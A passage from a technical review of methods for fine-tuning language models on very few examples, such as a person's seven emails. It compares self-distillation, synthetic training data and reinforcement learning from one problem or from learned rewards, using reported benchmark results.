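The reward interpretation assumes that the prompted model is close to the best one available, so the prompted model should do the task nearly perfectly while staying close to the current model. Shenfeld and colleagues tested both conditions with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ToolAlpaca, where a model has to choose the right call to a piece of software. The model got 42% of examples right without a demonstration and 100% with one.

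But the demonstration was the correct call for that same request, so copying it would also have scored 100%. A check of 50 of the teacher's reasoning traces found valid reasoning in every one, which suggests that the teacher was doing more than copying. A similar test of style would need a judge.

In the other condition, the teacher, which the student is trained to match, was 0.68 nats from the original model, while a model trained with SFT on the same demonstrations was 1.26 nats away. This comparison doesn't measure how far the student itself moved.

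### Results on skills and facts

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one skill at a time, then retested it on six general benchmarks, including tests of common sense, programming and following precise instructions. The model averaged 65.5% on these before training. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Skill | New skill, before | New skill, SFT | New skill, SDFT | General tests, SFT | General tests, SDFT |
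|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

SDFT learned more than SFT and forgot much less. The largest loss was in instruction following, where training on chemistry lowered the score from 74.3% to 35.3% with SFT and to 66.8% with SDFT. DFT, which weights each token by the model's own probability, scored between SFT and SDFT on the general tests. When one model learned all three skills in turn, it kept the earlier ones with SDFT, but with SFT it lost much of each skill once it started on the next.

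To test how well the model learned new facts, the team used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after the model's training data ended. SDFT got every detail right on 89% of questions, compared with 80% for SFT and 91% for the original model with the right article in its prompt. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid, SDFT scored 98% and SFT 80%. The teacher had both the article and a worked answer in its prompt. When it had only the article, SDFT got every detail right on 75% of questions instead of 89%.

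On-policy training contributed part of the gain. On tool use, training the student on text written by the same teacher beat ordinary SFT but did worse than SDFT.

SDFT's advantage over SFT also depended on model size. On the chemistry questions, SDFT did worse with a 3B model, four points better with a 7B model and seven points better with a 14B model. Small models make less use of a demonstration in the prompt, so they are worse teachers.

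SDFT also helped a reasoning model that had only final answers to learn from. Olmo-3-7B-Think answered 31.2% of medical questions correctly before training. SFT lowered its accuracy to 23.5% and cut its average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273, because the short demonstrations taught it to reason less. SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7%, and responses averaged 4,180 tokens.

SDFT used about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and took four times as long, because the student has to write answers during training. This would hardly matter for seven emails, since SFT took about two minutes in the DITTO experiments. The student can also pick up phrases such as "Based on the text…" from a teacher whose prompt includes a text. Shenfeld and colleagues avoided this by leaving the first few tokens out of the loss, which they acknowledge is a makeshift solution.

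### How many demonstrations SDFT used

None of SDFT's experiments was data-limited in the sense used here. The medical set had about 20,000 examples, and the tool-use set came from a collection of about 3,000 simulated cases. The chemistry set was three quarters of an existing question set, with demonstrations written by GPT-4o. For the disaster articles, GPT-5 wrote questions and answers in batches of 100, producing about five times as much text as the articles' 200,000 tokens. Each training step used 16 to 64 examples, more than the whole set of seven emails.

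SFT usually stopped improving after one pass through the data, while SDFT typically benefited from two to four. This is encouraging for small datasets, where the model has to go over the same examples many times. But two to four passes over thousands of examples is very different from dozens of passes over seven emails, and SDFT would give the teacher the same seven on every pass.

### Less variety

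Several methods similar to SDFT appeared at almost the same time. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which puts feedback in the teacher's prompt, such as an error message or another attempt that worked. Zhao and colleagues' On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD) gives the teacher a reference solution to a mathematics problem. Most of the criticism concerns SDPO and OPSD, so not all of it applies to SDFT.

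*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) compared a version of SDPO with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards attempts a program marks as correct. On science questions, Qwen3-8B was right in 72.7% of single attempts after self-distillation and 71.9% after GRPO. With 16 attempts per question, it found at least one right answer for 78.7% of questions after self-distillation and 83.6% after GRPO. The differences were larger for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, with self-distillation 7 points ahead of GRPO on single attempts and 8.5 points behind with 16.

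Their explanation starts with two correct answers, one $k$ times as probable as the other before training. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives both the same reward, so in theory the ratio stays at $k$. Under self-distillation with a fixed teacher, it becomes

$$k\,\exp\left(\frac{i_1-i_2}{1+\beta}\right)$$

where $i_1$ and $i_2$ are the average amounts by which the demonstrations raise each answer's log-probability, and $\beta$ is the weight of a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If one answer is twice as probable and the demonstrations favour it by 1 nat more, then without a penalty the ratio goes from 2 to 5.4. In SDPO the demonstrations come from the model's own correct answers, which mostly resemble its commonest answer, so the common answer becomes commoner still.

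The seven emails come from the person, so the demonstrations would favour the person's habits over the model's, but this may not keep the output varied. Nicolicioiu and colleagues also trained a small model to find paths through a graph, using demonstrations from other models that took many different routes. The small model still used few routes, however varied the demonstrations were.

Shenfeld and colleagues reported that SDFT's lead over SFT held for up to 128 attempts per question. Both findings can be right, because they compared SDFT with SFT and the starting model, not with reinforcement learning. SFT is the more relevant comparison for someone with seven emails and no program to mark them.

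### Gains that don't carry over

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues raised a more serious objection in October 2026, in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* SDPO's best-known result was a score of 48.8% on a programming benchmark, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, but Hübotter and colleagues had trained on all of the benchmark's problems and tested on the same problems with additional test cases. When Adhinarta and colleagues split the problems into separate training and test sets, SDPO lowered three models' scores on the unseen problems by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points, while GRPO raised them by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6.

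They found a similar drop in scores on subjects the model wasn't trained on. After 200 training steps, SDPO and GRPO scored about the same on the subject used for training, averaging 66.1% and 67.0%. But training with SDPO on any one of four sciences lowered the average score on the other subjects by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it slightly. SDFT did better at avoiding forgetting, though the methods, starting models and tests of general ability also differ.

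An OPSD experiment tested whether the teacher needed a reference solution. Qwen3-8B averaged 63.1% on competition mathematics before training. After training, it averaged 65.0% when the teacher had the reference solution to the same problem, 65.3% when the teacher had no solution and 65.1% when it had the solution to a different problem. The student seems to have learned mainly from the teacher's tendency to reason at length.

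Their last test bears on SDFT's theory. If the prompted teacher were the best nearby model, training towards it would change the weights in the same direction as reinforcement learning. They measured how closely each method's update matched the reinforcement learning update on unseen problems, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 the exact opposite. For Qwen3-8B on mathematics, GRPO scored 0.12 and OPSD about −0.16. But this measure doesn't always predict improvement. SFT scored −0.08 but raised the same model's accuracy with thinking mode off from 19.3% to 50.0%.

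*On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) compared the signals the student received when the teacher's prompt contained different solutions. On problems with images, a solution to an unrelated problem produced only about a quarter of the usual signal, so the content of the solution did matter. On text-only problems it produced about half, which is closer to the October result.

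They also found that self-distillation helped even when the solutions were wrong. With solutions from a larger model, it improved text-only mathematics by 1.95 points whether the final answers were correct or incorrect. On the image problems, it gained 3.69 points with correct solutions and 2.98 with incorrect ones, while SFT's gain fell from 2.06 to 0.93. The correct and incorrect solutions differed mostly at the end, and many of the student's answers reached the length limit before that point. If the same is true of emails, a teacher might pass on the general manner of a demonstration more strongly than its details, as the person wants. But all of these problems were in mathematics, and both models had 4 billion weights.

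### Which information helps the student

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews research on mathematical reasoning up to August 2026 and concludes that extra information in the teacher's prompt helps only if the student can later work it out itself. A teacher that already has the answer stops hesitating and checking, and the student learns to skip those steps too. In one study the review cites, this lowered reasoning models' scores by up to 17% in relative terms. SDFT's result on medical questions was the opposite, but it came from one reasoning model and one task.

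With emails, for example, the student can learn to write "Cheers" because the author almost always does. It can't work out from the request that the meeting is on Friday, so a teacher with the original email in its prompt trains it to guess the day. Putting the day in the request would solve this, as it would for SFT.

Robert and Qader advise against using on-policy self-distillation naively in production. They also warn that many reported gains may be noise. AIME, a common mathematics test, has only 30 questions, and scores can differ by up to 15 points between two runs of the same model. They recommend repeating any result on another model family, because even a random training signal can raise the scores of Qwen models.

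They suggest that SFT causes the most forgetting, self-distillation less and reinforcement learning the least. They acknowledge that the order of the last two is disputed, because Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO did less damage to earlier abilities than GRPO.

### Collapse on base models

Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, found that SDPO's accuracy fell to nearly zero when they trained the base model Qwen3-4B-Base. They think a base model can't interpret the feedback in its prompt, so it gives the student bad targets. Their own method, which trains the teacher as well as the student, delayed the collapse but still did worse than GRPO. Both self-distillation methods also collapsed on hard mathematics.

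It is therefore unclear whether the person with seven emails should start from a base model or an instruction-tuned one. The Spectrum Suite results suggest that base models follow examples in the prompt more closely, which should make them better teachers of style. But self-distillation seems to need an instruction-tuned model, which has a strong style of its own. The failure on base models involved feedback on wrong answers, though, and following a few example emails may be easier for them.

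### The teacher has the same prior

The teacher and the student are the same model, so they start with the same default style. The emails in the teacher's prompt weaken that style but don't remove it, and the student can learn only the change they produce. If the teacher were GPT-4o with an author's examples in its prompt, the student would also learn the formal connecting words that GPT-4o kept using.

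For a model the person can train, the prompted teacher may do worse than the same model after plain SFT. In the DITTO experiments, Mistral won more comparisons after SFT than with the seven examples in its prompt, for both sets of writers. A student that matched its prompted teacher perfectly would therefore have done worse than the SFT model. Chlon and Huang's formula leads to the same conclusion, because a student that copies the prompted model can't use the emails any better than that model does.

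Shenfeld and colleagues found that SDFT struggled when the new behaviour required a fundamental change in how the model writes, such as from answering directly to writing out its reasoning. A new email style is probably a smaller change, but they didn't test one.

The limit is less strict when the teacher is updated as the student learns. In the sign-off example, the demonstration in the prompt raised the odds of "Cheers" from 1:4 to 3:2, a factor of six. If it always has this effect, then once the student reaches 60%, a teacher with the student's new weights gives "Cheers" a 90% probability. Once the student reaches 90%, the next teacher gives it 98%.

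A moving teacher can therefore make a habit more frequent than the prompt alone did, even exceeding the author's true rate of 90%. But if the emails in the prompt have no effect on some other habit, the factor for that habit is one, and more rounds won't change how often it appears.

SDFT's tests are fairly consistent with this. A teacher with frozen weights did consistently worse than one whose weights slowly followed the student's. Using the student's current weights as the teacher made training unstable, because small random changes fed back into the teacher and grew.

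### Learning from a user's replies

The teacher's prompt can also include the user's reply. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) applies SDPO to ordinary conversations. The method adds the user's next message to the prompt and recalculates the probability of each token in the model's original answer. Training then lowers the probability of the tokens that became less likely. In one example, the user asked for a more formal version of an email, and the words "Quick", "Hey" and "Just" became much less likely. An unrelated reply, such as a multiplication question, had almost no effect.

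They first trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations with other chatbots, which slightly raised its scores on tests of helpfulness and instruction following. Plain SFT on the chatbots' answers made the smaller Qwen3-4B much worse, partly because some answers came from older, weaker models.

Their experiment on personal style is closer to the seven emails. Qwen3-4B summarised posts for a simulated user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly writing. Its summaries won more than 85% of comparisons with the original model's after 50 exchanges, and more than 95% after 200. When the user's taste reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted.

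Fifty exchanges is within the data-limited range, though in each one the model got a reaction to its own writing rather than a demonstration. The trained model matched, and sometimes beat, the original model prompted with a full description of the user's taste. This is some evidence that repeated self-distillation can do better than a prompt, at least for a preference that a few words can describe.

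Another language model played the user and judged the results, so preferences it expressed clearly and recognised easily may have been unusually easy to learn. A real author may not be able to say what makes their emails sound like them, but they could still react to the model's drafts with comments such as "too long" or "I'd never say that", which take less time to write than another email.

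## Generating more training data from a few examples

Self-distillation uses the prompted model's probabilities as the target. A simpler approach is to put the seven emails in the prompt, have the model write a hundred more, and train on this synthetic data with ordinary SFT. Synthetic data works well for teaching models facts and how to follow instructions. Style is harder to teach this way because the model writing the extra emails has the style that the training is supposed to remove.

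### From 175 tasks to 52,445

The best-known early version is *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wanted to teach GPT-3, a base model, to follow instructions without having people write thousands of examples. They wrote 175 tasks, each with one worked answer. A program then showed GPT-3 eight instructions at a time, six written by people and two that GPT-3 had written earlier, and GPT-3 wrote similar new ones, followed by inputs and answers. The program discarded instructions that overlapped heavily with existing ones and added the rest to the pool.

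This produced 52,445 instructions. A team member checked 200 of them, each with one example, and found that the instruction, input and answer were all valid in only 54%. Training on the data still raised GPT-3's score on 119 unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100, close to the 40.8 of an InstructGPT model trained on human demonstrations. Before training, GPT-3 mostly produced irrelevant or repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point, so even flawed examples helped.

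Human ratings of the model's answers almost stopped improving after about 16,000 training instructions. When a stronger InstructGPT model rewrote all the answers in the training data, the result improved by 10%, so by then improving the answers helped more than adding examples.

GPT-3 also filled gaps with the most likely text. When asked for sentences to test a grammar checker, it usually wrote grammatical ones. Wang and colleagues expected the method to help most with common kinds of task and to be brittle on unusual ones. This is a problem for the person with seven emails, who wants the model to learn what is unusual about those emails.

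### Teaching a model a piece of news

In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) tested whether a model can learn a single new fact from text it has written about that fact. They invented 75 news items, 15 each in mathematics, coding, discoveries, records and world events, and wrote five multiple-choice questions about the consequences of each item. One item defines the "addiplication" of $x$ and $y$ as $(x+y)\cdot y$, and one of its questions asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28.

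They used instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion weights. With the item in the prompt, the models from 3B upwards answered most questions correctly. After plain fine-tuning on the item, the same models did poorly. To close that gap, each model wrote its own training data in one of three ways:

- paraphrases of the item
- paragraphs about its implications
- questions about the item, which the model then answered in a separate conversation with the item in its prompt (Self-QA)

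Self-QA's training examples contained the question and answer but not the item. Each item produced 1,024 short conversations, or 15,360 per subject, and training made four passes over them.

All three methods generally beat plain fine-tuning, and Self-QA worked best. In mathematics and coding, the larger models did almost as well after Self-QA as they did with the item in the prompt, but a clear gap remained in the other three subjects. The 0.5B and 1.5B models struggled even with the item in the prompt, and giving them training data written by larger models didn't solve the problem.

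Plain fine-tuning may lag partly because the models stop answering in the required form. Park and colleagues report each model's best checkpoint. When they used a fixed stopping point instead, the overall findings held, but plain fine-tuning almost always scored zero. Guessing would score 25%, so the zeros probably came from answers in the wrong form.

### Contextual shadowing

Park and colleagues also tried starting each training conversation with the news item, followed by a question and answer. The models learned almost nothing, at every size and with all three kinds of data. They call this contextual shadowing, and their explanation is that the model can already predict the answer from the news item, so the loss provides almost no training signal.

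As the comparison with DFT showed, SFT pushes less on a token that already has a high probability. Suppose the model gives "28" a probability of 5% without the definition and 98% with it. The push is 0.95 without the definition and 0.02 with it, about 48 times weaker.

For the emails, shadowing helps when the prompt includes "Friday", as suggested earlier, because the model is then less likely to learn to mention Friday in every email. But if the training prompt also describes the style ("short, opens with Hey, signs off with Cheers"), the model learns less about writing that way when the prompt doesn't describe it.

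Fine-tuning also sometimes made a model worse at answering with the item in its prompt as the model got better at answering from memory, though longer training often reversed this.

### How many versions a fact needs

*SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for how much synthetic text is needed. The researchers had Qwen2.5-7B rewrite 200 Wikipedia passages using seven prompts, such as one for a case study and one for a discussion between two readers. They then trained the same model on the rewrites and asked it 974 questions about the passages.

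| Qwen2.5-7B | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| No training, no passage | 31.3 |
| Trained on rephrasings | 86.9 |
| Trained on questions and answers | 89.6 |
| Trained on all seven kinds of rewriting | 91.3 |
| No training, passage in the prompt | 91.4 |

The training text came to 120 million tokens, about 4,000 times the length of the originals, with up to 3,200 rewrites per passage. Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, found the same pattern with 117 news articles and Llama-2-7B. Training on the articles alone helped a little, and training on varied rewrites helped much more, even when Llama-2 itself wrote them. They found it odd that a model should need about 20 versions of a document to learn its contents.

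*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) reports that a model trained on a single passage reached 33.5% accuracy, and 46.3% when the training data also included implications of the passage written by GPT-4.1. *PASTA* (2026) raised a model's accuracy on news published after its training cutoff from 2% to as much as 82%, and found that generated questions and answers mattered more than rewritten articles.

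The variety of the generated text matters as well as its quantity. *Self-Adapting Language Models* also trains the generator with reinforcement learning, rewarding text that improves the trained model's answers. In tests by Tang and colleagues, that generator scored highest on small amounts of text but levelled off at 74.2% because its rewrites had become very similar.

### One email turned into twenty

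All of these methods keep the facts fixed and vary the wording. An email style needs the opposite, because the wording should stay the author's while the facts change. Suppose the person gives a chat model this email and asks for twenty more like it, for other occasions:

> Hey Tom, can't do Friday, boiler man's coming. Tuesday? Cheers, Sam

A typical result might be:

> Hi Anna, Unfortunately I can't make Thursday, as I have a dentist appointment. Would Monday work instead? Cheers, Sam

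The counts below are invented, but they show the likely pattern.

| Feature of the original | Emails that keep it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Turns down a meeting and suggests another day | 20 |
| Under 25 words | 18 |
| Signs off with "Cheers" | 12 |
| Leaves out the subject ("can't do Friday") | 5 |
| Asks a one-word question ("Tuesday?") | 2 |

Generated text keeps the example's topic and length because the model can treat them as instructions. The other features require words that are unlikely under the chat model, so each one carries over only when the example in the prompt outweighs the model's usual tendencies.

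Park and colleagues' samples show this drift in real text. A 3B model paraphrased a 23-word item about a virus that makes raw chicken safe to eat in 21 words. It kept the main fact but changed "discovered" to "uncovered" and "expected to revolutionize" to "anticipated to dramatically improve". A 7B model changed "closer than" to "thereby surpassing", and the 0.5B model began one paraphrase with "Certainly, here is the paraphrased version". The prompts asked for different wording, so these samples don't show models failing to copy a style, but they do suggest what wording a model tends to choose when it is free to change the original.

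Generating more emails doesn't correct the drift. In the earlier example, the author signs off with "Cheers" 90% of the time, and the prompted model does so 60% of the time. The share of generated emails with "Cheers" will typically be within about 11 percentage points of 60% in a batch of 20, and within about 1.5 points in a batch of 1,000. SFT on the larger batch therefore teaches the model to use "Cheers" very close to 60% of the time. This is effectively context distillation, except that the student trains on the teacher's sampled text instead of its probabilities.

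The person could ask the same model to throw out emails that don't sound like the author. But the tendency that leads the model to write "Unfortunately I can't make Thursday" may also lead it to accept that sentence. Suppose it accepts 90% of the emails that drop the subject and 80% of the others. From the batch above, it would keep an average of 4.5 of the 5 faithful emails and 12 of the other 15, which raises the faithful share from 25% to only 27%.

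Such a filter can still be useful. In the DITTO experiments, GPT-4 was better at telling a person from a machine than at telling two people apart, so a model may catch a blatantly generic email but miss one that is informal in the wrong way. Self-Instruct's overlap filter would be worse for this purpose. If an author always writes "Hey" and "Cheers", a strict overlap limit would tend to remove the emails most faithful to their style.

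### Preference pairs made from a profile

A model can also generate examples of a person's preferences. *GRAVITY* (Dey, Rosa and colleagues, 2025) did this for 400 Amazon book reviewers. The aim was to rewrite book descriptions to suit each reader.

Dey and colleagues used each reader's reviews to build a profile covering age group, gender, country, favourite genres and five personality traits. They also used GPT-4o to classify each reader as supporting, opposing or neutral towards 150 statements of values. For each statement, GPT-4o then wrote three pairs of scenarios, with one scenario in each pair agreeing with the statement and the other contradicting it. They used the reader's profile to choose the preferred scenario in each pair. Together with similar pairs for genres and personality, this gave about 1,000 pairs per reader. They used all the readers' pairs to train one shared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct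 model with DPO, including the reader's profile in every prompt.

They also tried SFT on the same material. A GPT-4o judge, playing each reader, compared the descriptions.

| Method | Preferred to the original description (%) | Ranked first of all methods (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting with no personal information | 63.5 | 1.0 |
| Summary of the reader in the prompt | 72.0 | 4.5 |
| SFT on the profile data | 72.6 | 20.3 |
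| DPO on pairs based only on demographics | 79.0 | 20.8 |
| DPO on the profile pairs | 82.7 | 24.5 |

DPO did better than SFT, but the two differed in their training examples as well as their loss. The SFT examples were statements of what a reader with given demographics would choose, so the model was trained to predict choices and never saw the rejected option. SFT may have done worse because of that format.

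The judge is also a problem because GPT-4o inferred the readers' values, wrote the value scenarios and judged the results from a persona based on the same reviews. A mistake about a reader could pass through every stage unnoticed, so Dey and colleagues ran a study with 120 people in the United States, Brazil, Japan and India. Participants ranked GRAVITY's description first 61.3% of the time, a prompting method's 30.9% and the original 7.8%. These results support the method as a whole, but the participants didn't compare DPO with SFT.

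### Does synthetic data add information?

A model that writes new emails knows this author only through the seven it has seen. In information theory, the data-processing inequality makes this precise. If $A$ is the author's habits, $E$ the seven emails and $S$ the generated text, then

$$I(A;S)\le I(A;E)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about the other. If a habit appears in none of the seven emails, no amount of generated text can reveal that the author has it. The exception is an author whose work was in the model's pretraining data, such as a well-known journalist.

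In GRAVITY, the 1,000 pairs can't contain more information about a reader than the reader's profile does, because the profile determines the winner of every pair. The profile records one of three verdicts on each of 150 statements, which amounts to at most 238 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Five high-or-low traits add five more bits, and the genres add a little.

Generated data can still help because SFT makes poor use of the information it has. An ideal learner would gain nothing from a paraphrase of a passage it had already read, but Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 31% to 87% after training on paraphrases. Lampinen and colleagues similarly found that adding a model's own inferences to the training data let fine-tuning catch up with prompting. GRAVITY's pairs may work in the same way, by teaching the model how to use a profile already in its prompt.

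Both arguments can be true, and the evidence on facts fits both. Tang and colleagues' model improved until it matched the score it got with the passages in its prompt, and there was little left to gain. That score isn't a strict ceiling, because a prompted model makes mistakes too. Tang and colleagues cite one method, Active Reading, that beat models given the full text. Self-Instruct's 10% gain from a stronger model's answers did come from new information, but that information was about how to do the tasks.

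For style, a direct test would compare a model trained on seven real emails, one trained on the same seven plus hundreds of generated ones, and one trained on fourteen real emails. If generated text only helps the model learn from the examples it already has, the generated emails should improve its imitation of habits that appear in the seven emails, but not of habits that are missing from them. The extra real emails should improve both. None of the studies here ran this test on a person's writing.

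New information has to come from the person. They could choose the best of the twenty generated emails, and the model would learn something from each choice, provided some of the twenty sound like them. Shaikh and colleagues compared preferences with demonstrations and showed that a model learns little from people's choices when all the options come from an unadapted model.

Generating only the prompts is a safer use of synthetic text, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did for their novelists, because the model is then trained to write only the author's own words. The person could also use find-and-replace to swap names and days in their real emails. That makes the model less likely to memorise "Friday" and leaves "can't do" as they wrote it.

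## Learning from a reward when examples are few

A demonstration gives the model one answer to copy, and each further epoch repeats that answer. A reward scores whatever the model writes, so a single prompt can supply as many training attempts as computing time allows. This is simplest when a program can check the answer, as with a mathematics problem that has a known solution.

GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model attempt each prompt several times and compares the attempts. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of eight attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each right attempt a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to those weights.

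If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem half the time produces both right and wrong attempts in 99% of groups of eight, but a model with a 1% success rate does so in only 8% of groups.

### Reinforcement learning from one problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model for mathematics, on a single problem. They filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight answers to each copy, so the model made 1,024 attempts per training step. The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and average percentage accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

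| Training problems | MATH500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| 1 | 73.6 | 35.7 |
| 2 | 74.8 | 36.6 |
| 1,209 | 73.6 | 35.9 |

They picked the problem by training on all 1,209 and ranking them by how much the model's accuracy on each one varied between epochs, so choosing a single example still required the whole set. The search may not have mattered much, though, because twelve of the fourteen problems they tried one at a time raised the MATH500 score by 28 to 38 points. The model almost never earned a reward on the other two, which had a wrong answer key or were too hard for it.

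The model learned to solve its training problem almost every time within 100 steps, yet its scores on other problems kept rising for more than a thousand steps after that. It eventually overfit. After about 1,400 steps (1.4 million attempts) on one of the problems, its reasoning on that problem turned into gibberish in several languages mixed with the correct calculation, but its answers to test problems stayed readable and accurate. An SFT model trained on one answer 1.4 million times would have learned to recite it long before then.

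### What the one problem taught

Much of the improvement was in how the model presented its answers. Before training, it sometimes repeated a stray word and never gave a final answer. The later conference version of *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* attributes all but 8.6 of the 37.6 points gained on MATH500 to correcting the format.

Some of the gain didn't need a reward. Wang and colleagues also trained the model with only an entropy term, which encourages more varied output regardless of whether the answers are right, and MATH500 accuracy rose from 36.0% to 63.4% in 20 steps. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead trained Qwen2.5-7B to make its output less varied, also without using correct answers, and its score rose from 40.8% to 70.8%. Since opposite changes both helped, a good part of the gain probably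 comes from disrupting bad output patterns in these particular models.

Wu and colleagues then tested when one example is enough. They trained two models for 300 steps on one mathematics problem or one logic puzzle, and compared the results with those from training on the full sets.

| Model and test | No training (%) | One example (%) | Full set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 65.2 | 71.0 |
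| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic puzzles | 1.5 | 0.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 32.5 | 30.3 | 38.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, KOR-Bench operation puzzles | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |

Training on one example worked when the model could already do the task fairly often given many tries, and failed otherwise. Training on the full set of logic puzzles taught Qwen to solve puzzles it had almost never solved before, but a single puzzle didn't. Randomly chosen mathematics problems brought Qwen to 58.7% and 63.0%, not far behind the problem that Wang and colleagues' method picked.

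Another possible explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 question, it completed the rest word for word 21% of the time. But it never did this for the operation puzzles, where training on one example still raised its score from 27.2% to 69.2%. Wu and colleagues conclude that a single example brings out an ability the model already has, which fits Lambert's elicitation view.

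A chat model can already write an email, but rarely in this author's style. In the earlier example with 1,000 competing styles, the author's style started at 0.001%. At that rate, a step of 1,024 attempts would contain an email in the right style only about once in a hundred steps, so almost every step would have nothing to reward, even with a perfect checker. The person would first need to do a short SFT run or put the emails in the prompt to make good attempts more common.

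### Reinforcement fine-tuning as a service

OpenAI turned this kind of training into a product called reinforcement fine-tuning. The customer supplies example problems and a grader, a program or model that scores each answer. *On the second day of ship-mas, my AI sent to me* (2024) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised expert models "with very little training data" when the company previewed the product in December 2024. Chris McKay of Maginative reports the product's general release to verified organisations, for the reasoning model o4-mini.

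The phrase "very little" doesn't specify a number of examples, and Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the number needed depends on how well the model can already do the task. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* also limits the method to clear tasks with verifiable answers, which rules out training a model to sound like a particular person.

The service is almost gone because OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning platform it belongs to. According to the notice quoted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a tuned model keeps running only until OpenAI retires its base model. Customers in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* pointed out that o4-mini was the only model available for reinforcement fine-tuning and already had a shut-off date in 2026.

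Microsoft (2026) was still extending its own version in April, with training in more than 13 regions and three GPT-4.1 models as graders. That version also tunes o4-mini, so it may not be available much longer. Someone starting now would be safer with a model whose weights they can download, and Wang and colleagues have published their code.

### Taking the reward from an SFT model

For most writing tasks, no program can check the answer. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) instead derives a reward from the demonstrations in three steps.

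1. They train a base model on the demonstrations with ordinary SFT.
2. They define the reward for any answer as the logarithm of how much more likely SFT made it:

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{P_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{P_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)}$$

3. They continue training the SFT model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that keeps each update small. The model answers new prompts, earns the reward for each answer and pays a KL charge for drifting.

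DITTO and SDFT rely on the same kind of log ratio but never calculate it as a reward. In the method described here, step 3 needs only prompts, so the person with seven emails could write a hundred requests that none of the emails answers, and the model could practise on all of them.

The formula from the RLHF section shows where this training leads. If the SFT model serves as the reference and $\lambda$ is the weight of the KL charge, the ideal result is

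$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto P_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{P_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{P_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

So the reward pushes the model further in whatever direction SFT moved it. The table calculates this effect for two features of the emails with $\lambda=0.5$, one of the values Zhang and colleagues used. The author often signs off with "Cheers", while the late train appears in two of the seven emails only by chance. The rates before and after SFT are invented.

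| Feature | Author's true rate | Before SFT | After SFT | After the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cheers" | 90% | 20% | 60% | 98% |
| A late train | 5% | 2% | 10% | 77% |

SFT taught the model the real habit only partly, and training on the reward teaches it almost fully. But SFT also gave the model a slight tendency to mention late trains, and training on the reward strengthens this until late trains appear in three emails out of four. If the SFT model has memorised the training emails, they would earn the highest rewards. Real training stops well before this ideal point, so the effect would be milder but in the same direction.

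Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an overfitted SFT stage can make the reward less reliable on new prompts. They had little reason to worry about this, because their SFT stage used 326,000 examples. They describe the method as suited to scarce data, but the smallest set they varied was 9,000 answers written by GPT-4, which they added to the 326,000.

With Mistral-7B, the average score over tests of instruction following, mathematics, science questions and conversation was 30.0 after SFT and 32.4 after the reward stage. Extending SFT from two epochs to six lowered the score to 24.2, so the extra training helped only when the model learned from its own answers. SPIN reached 28.3. With Llama 3 8B, the reward stage raised instruction following from 28.4% to 41.5%, but accuracy on graduate-level science questions with written reasoning fell from 25.7% to 18.3%.

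### Training a critic to spot the expert

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, a method that learns the reward during training instead of fixing it beforehand. One model acts as both a writer, which answers questions, and a critic, which tries to tell the expert's answers from the writer's.

1. The program draws questions and the experts' answers to them.
2. The writer reasons about each question and answers it 16 times.
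3. The critic sees the expert's answer next to one of the writer's, reasons about them, and either picks the expert's or declares a tie.
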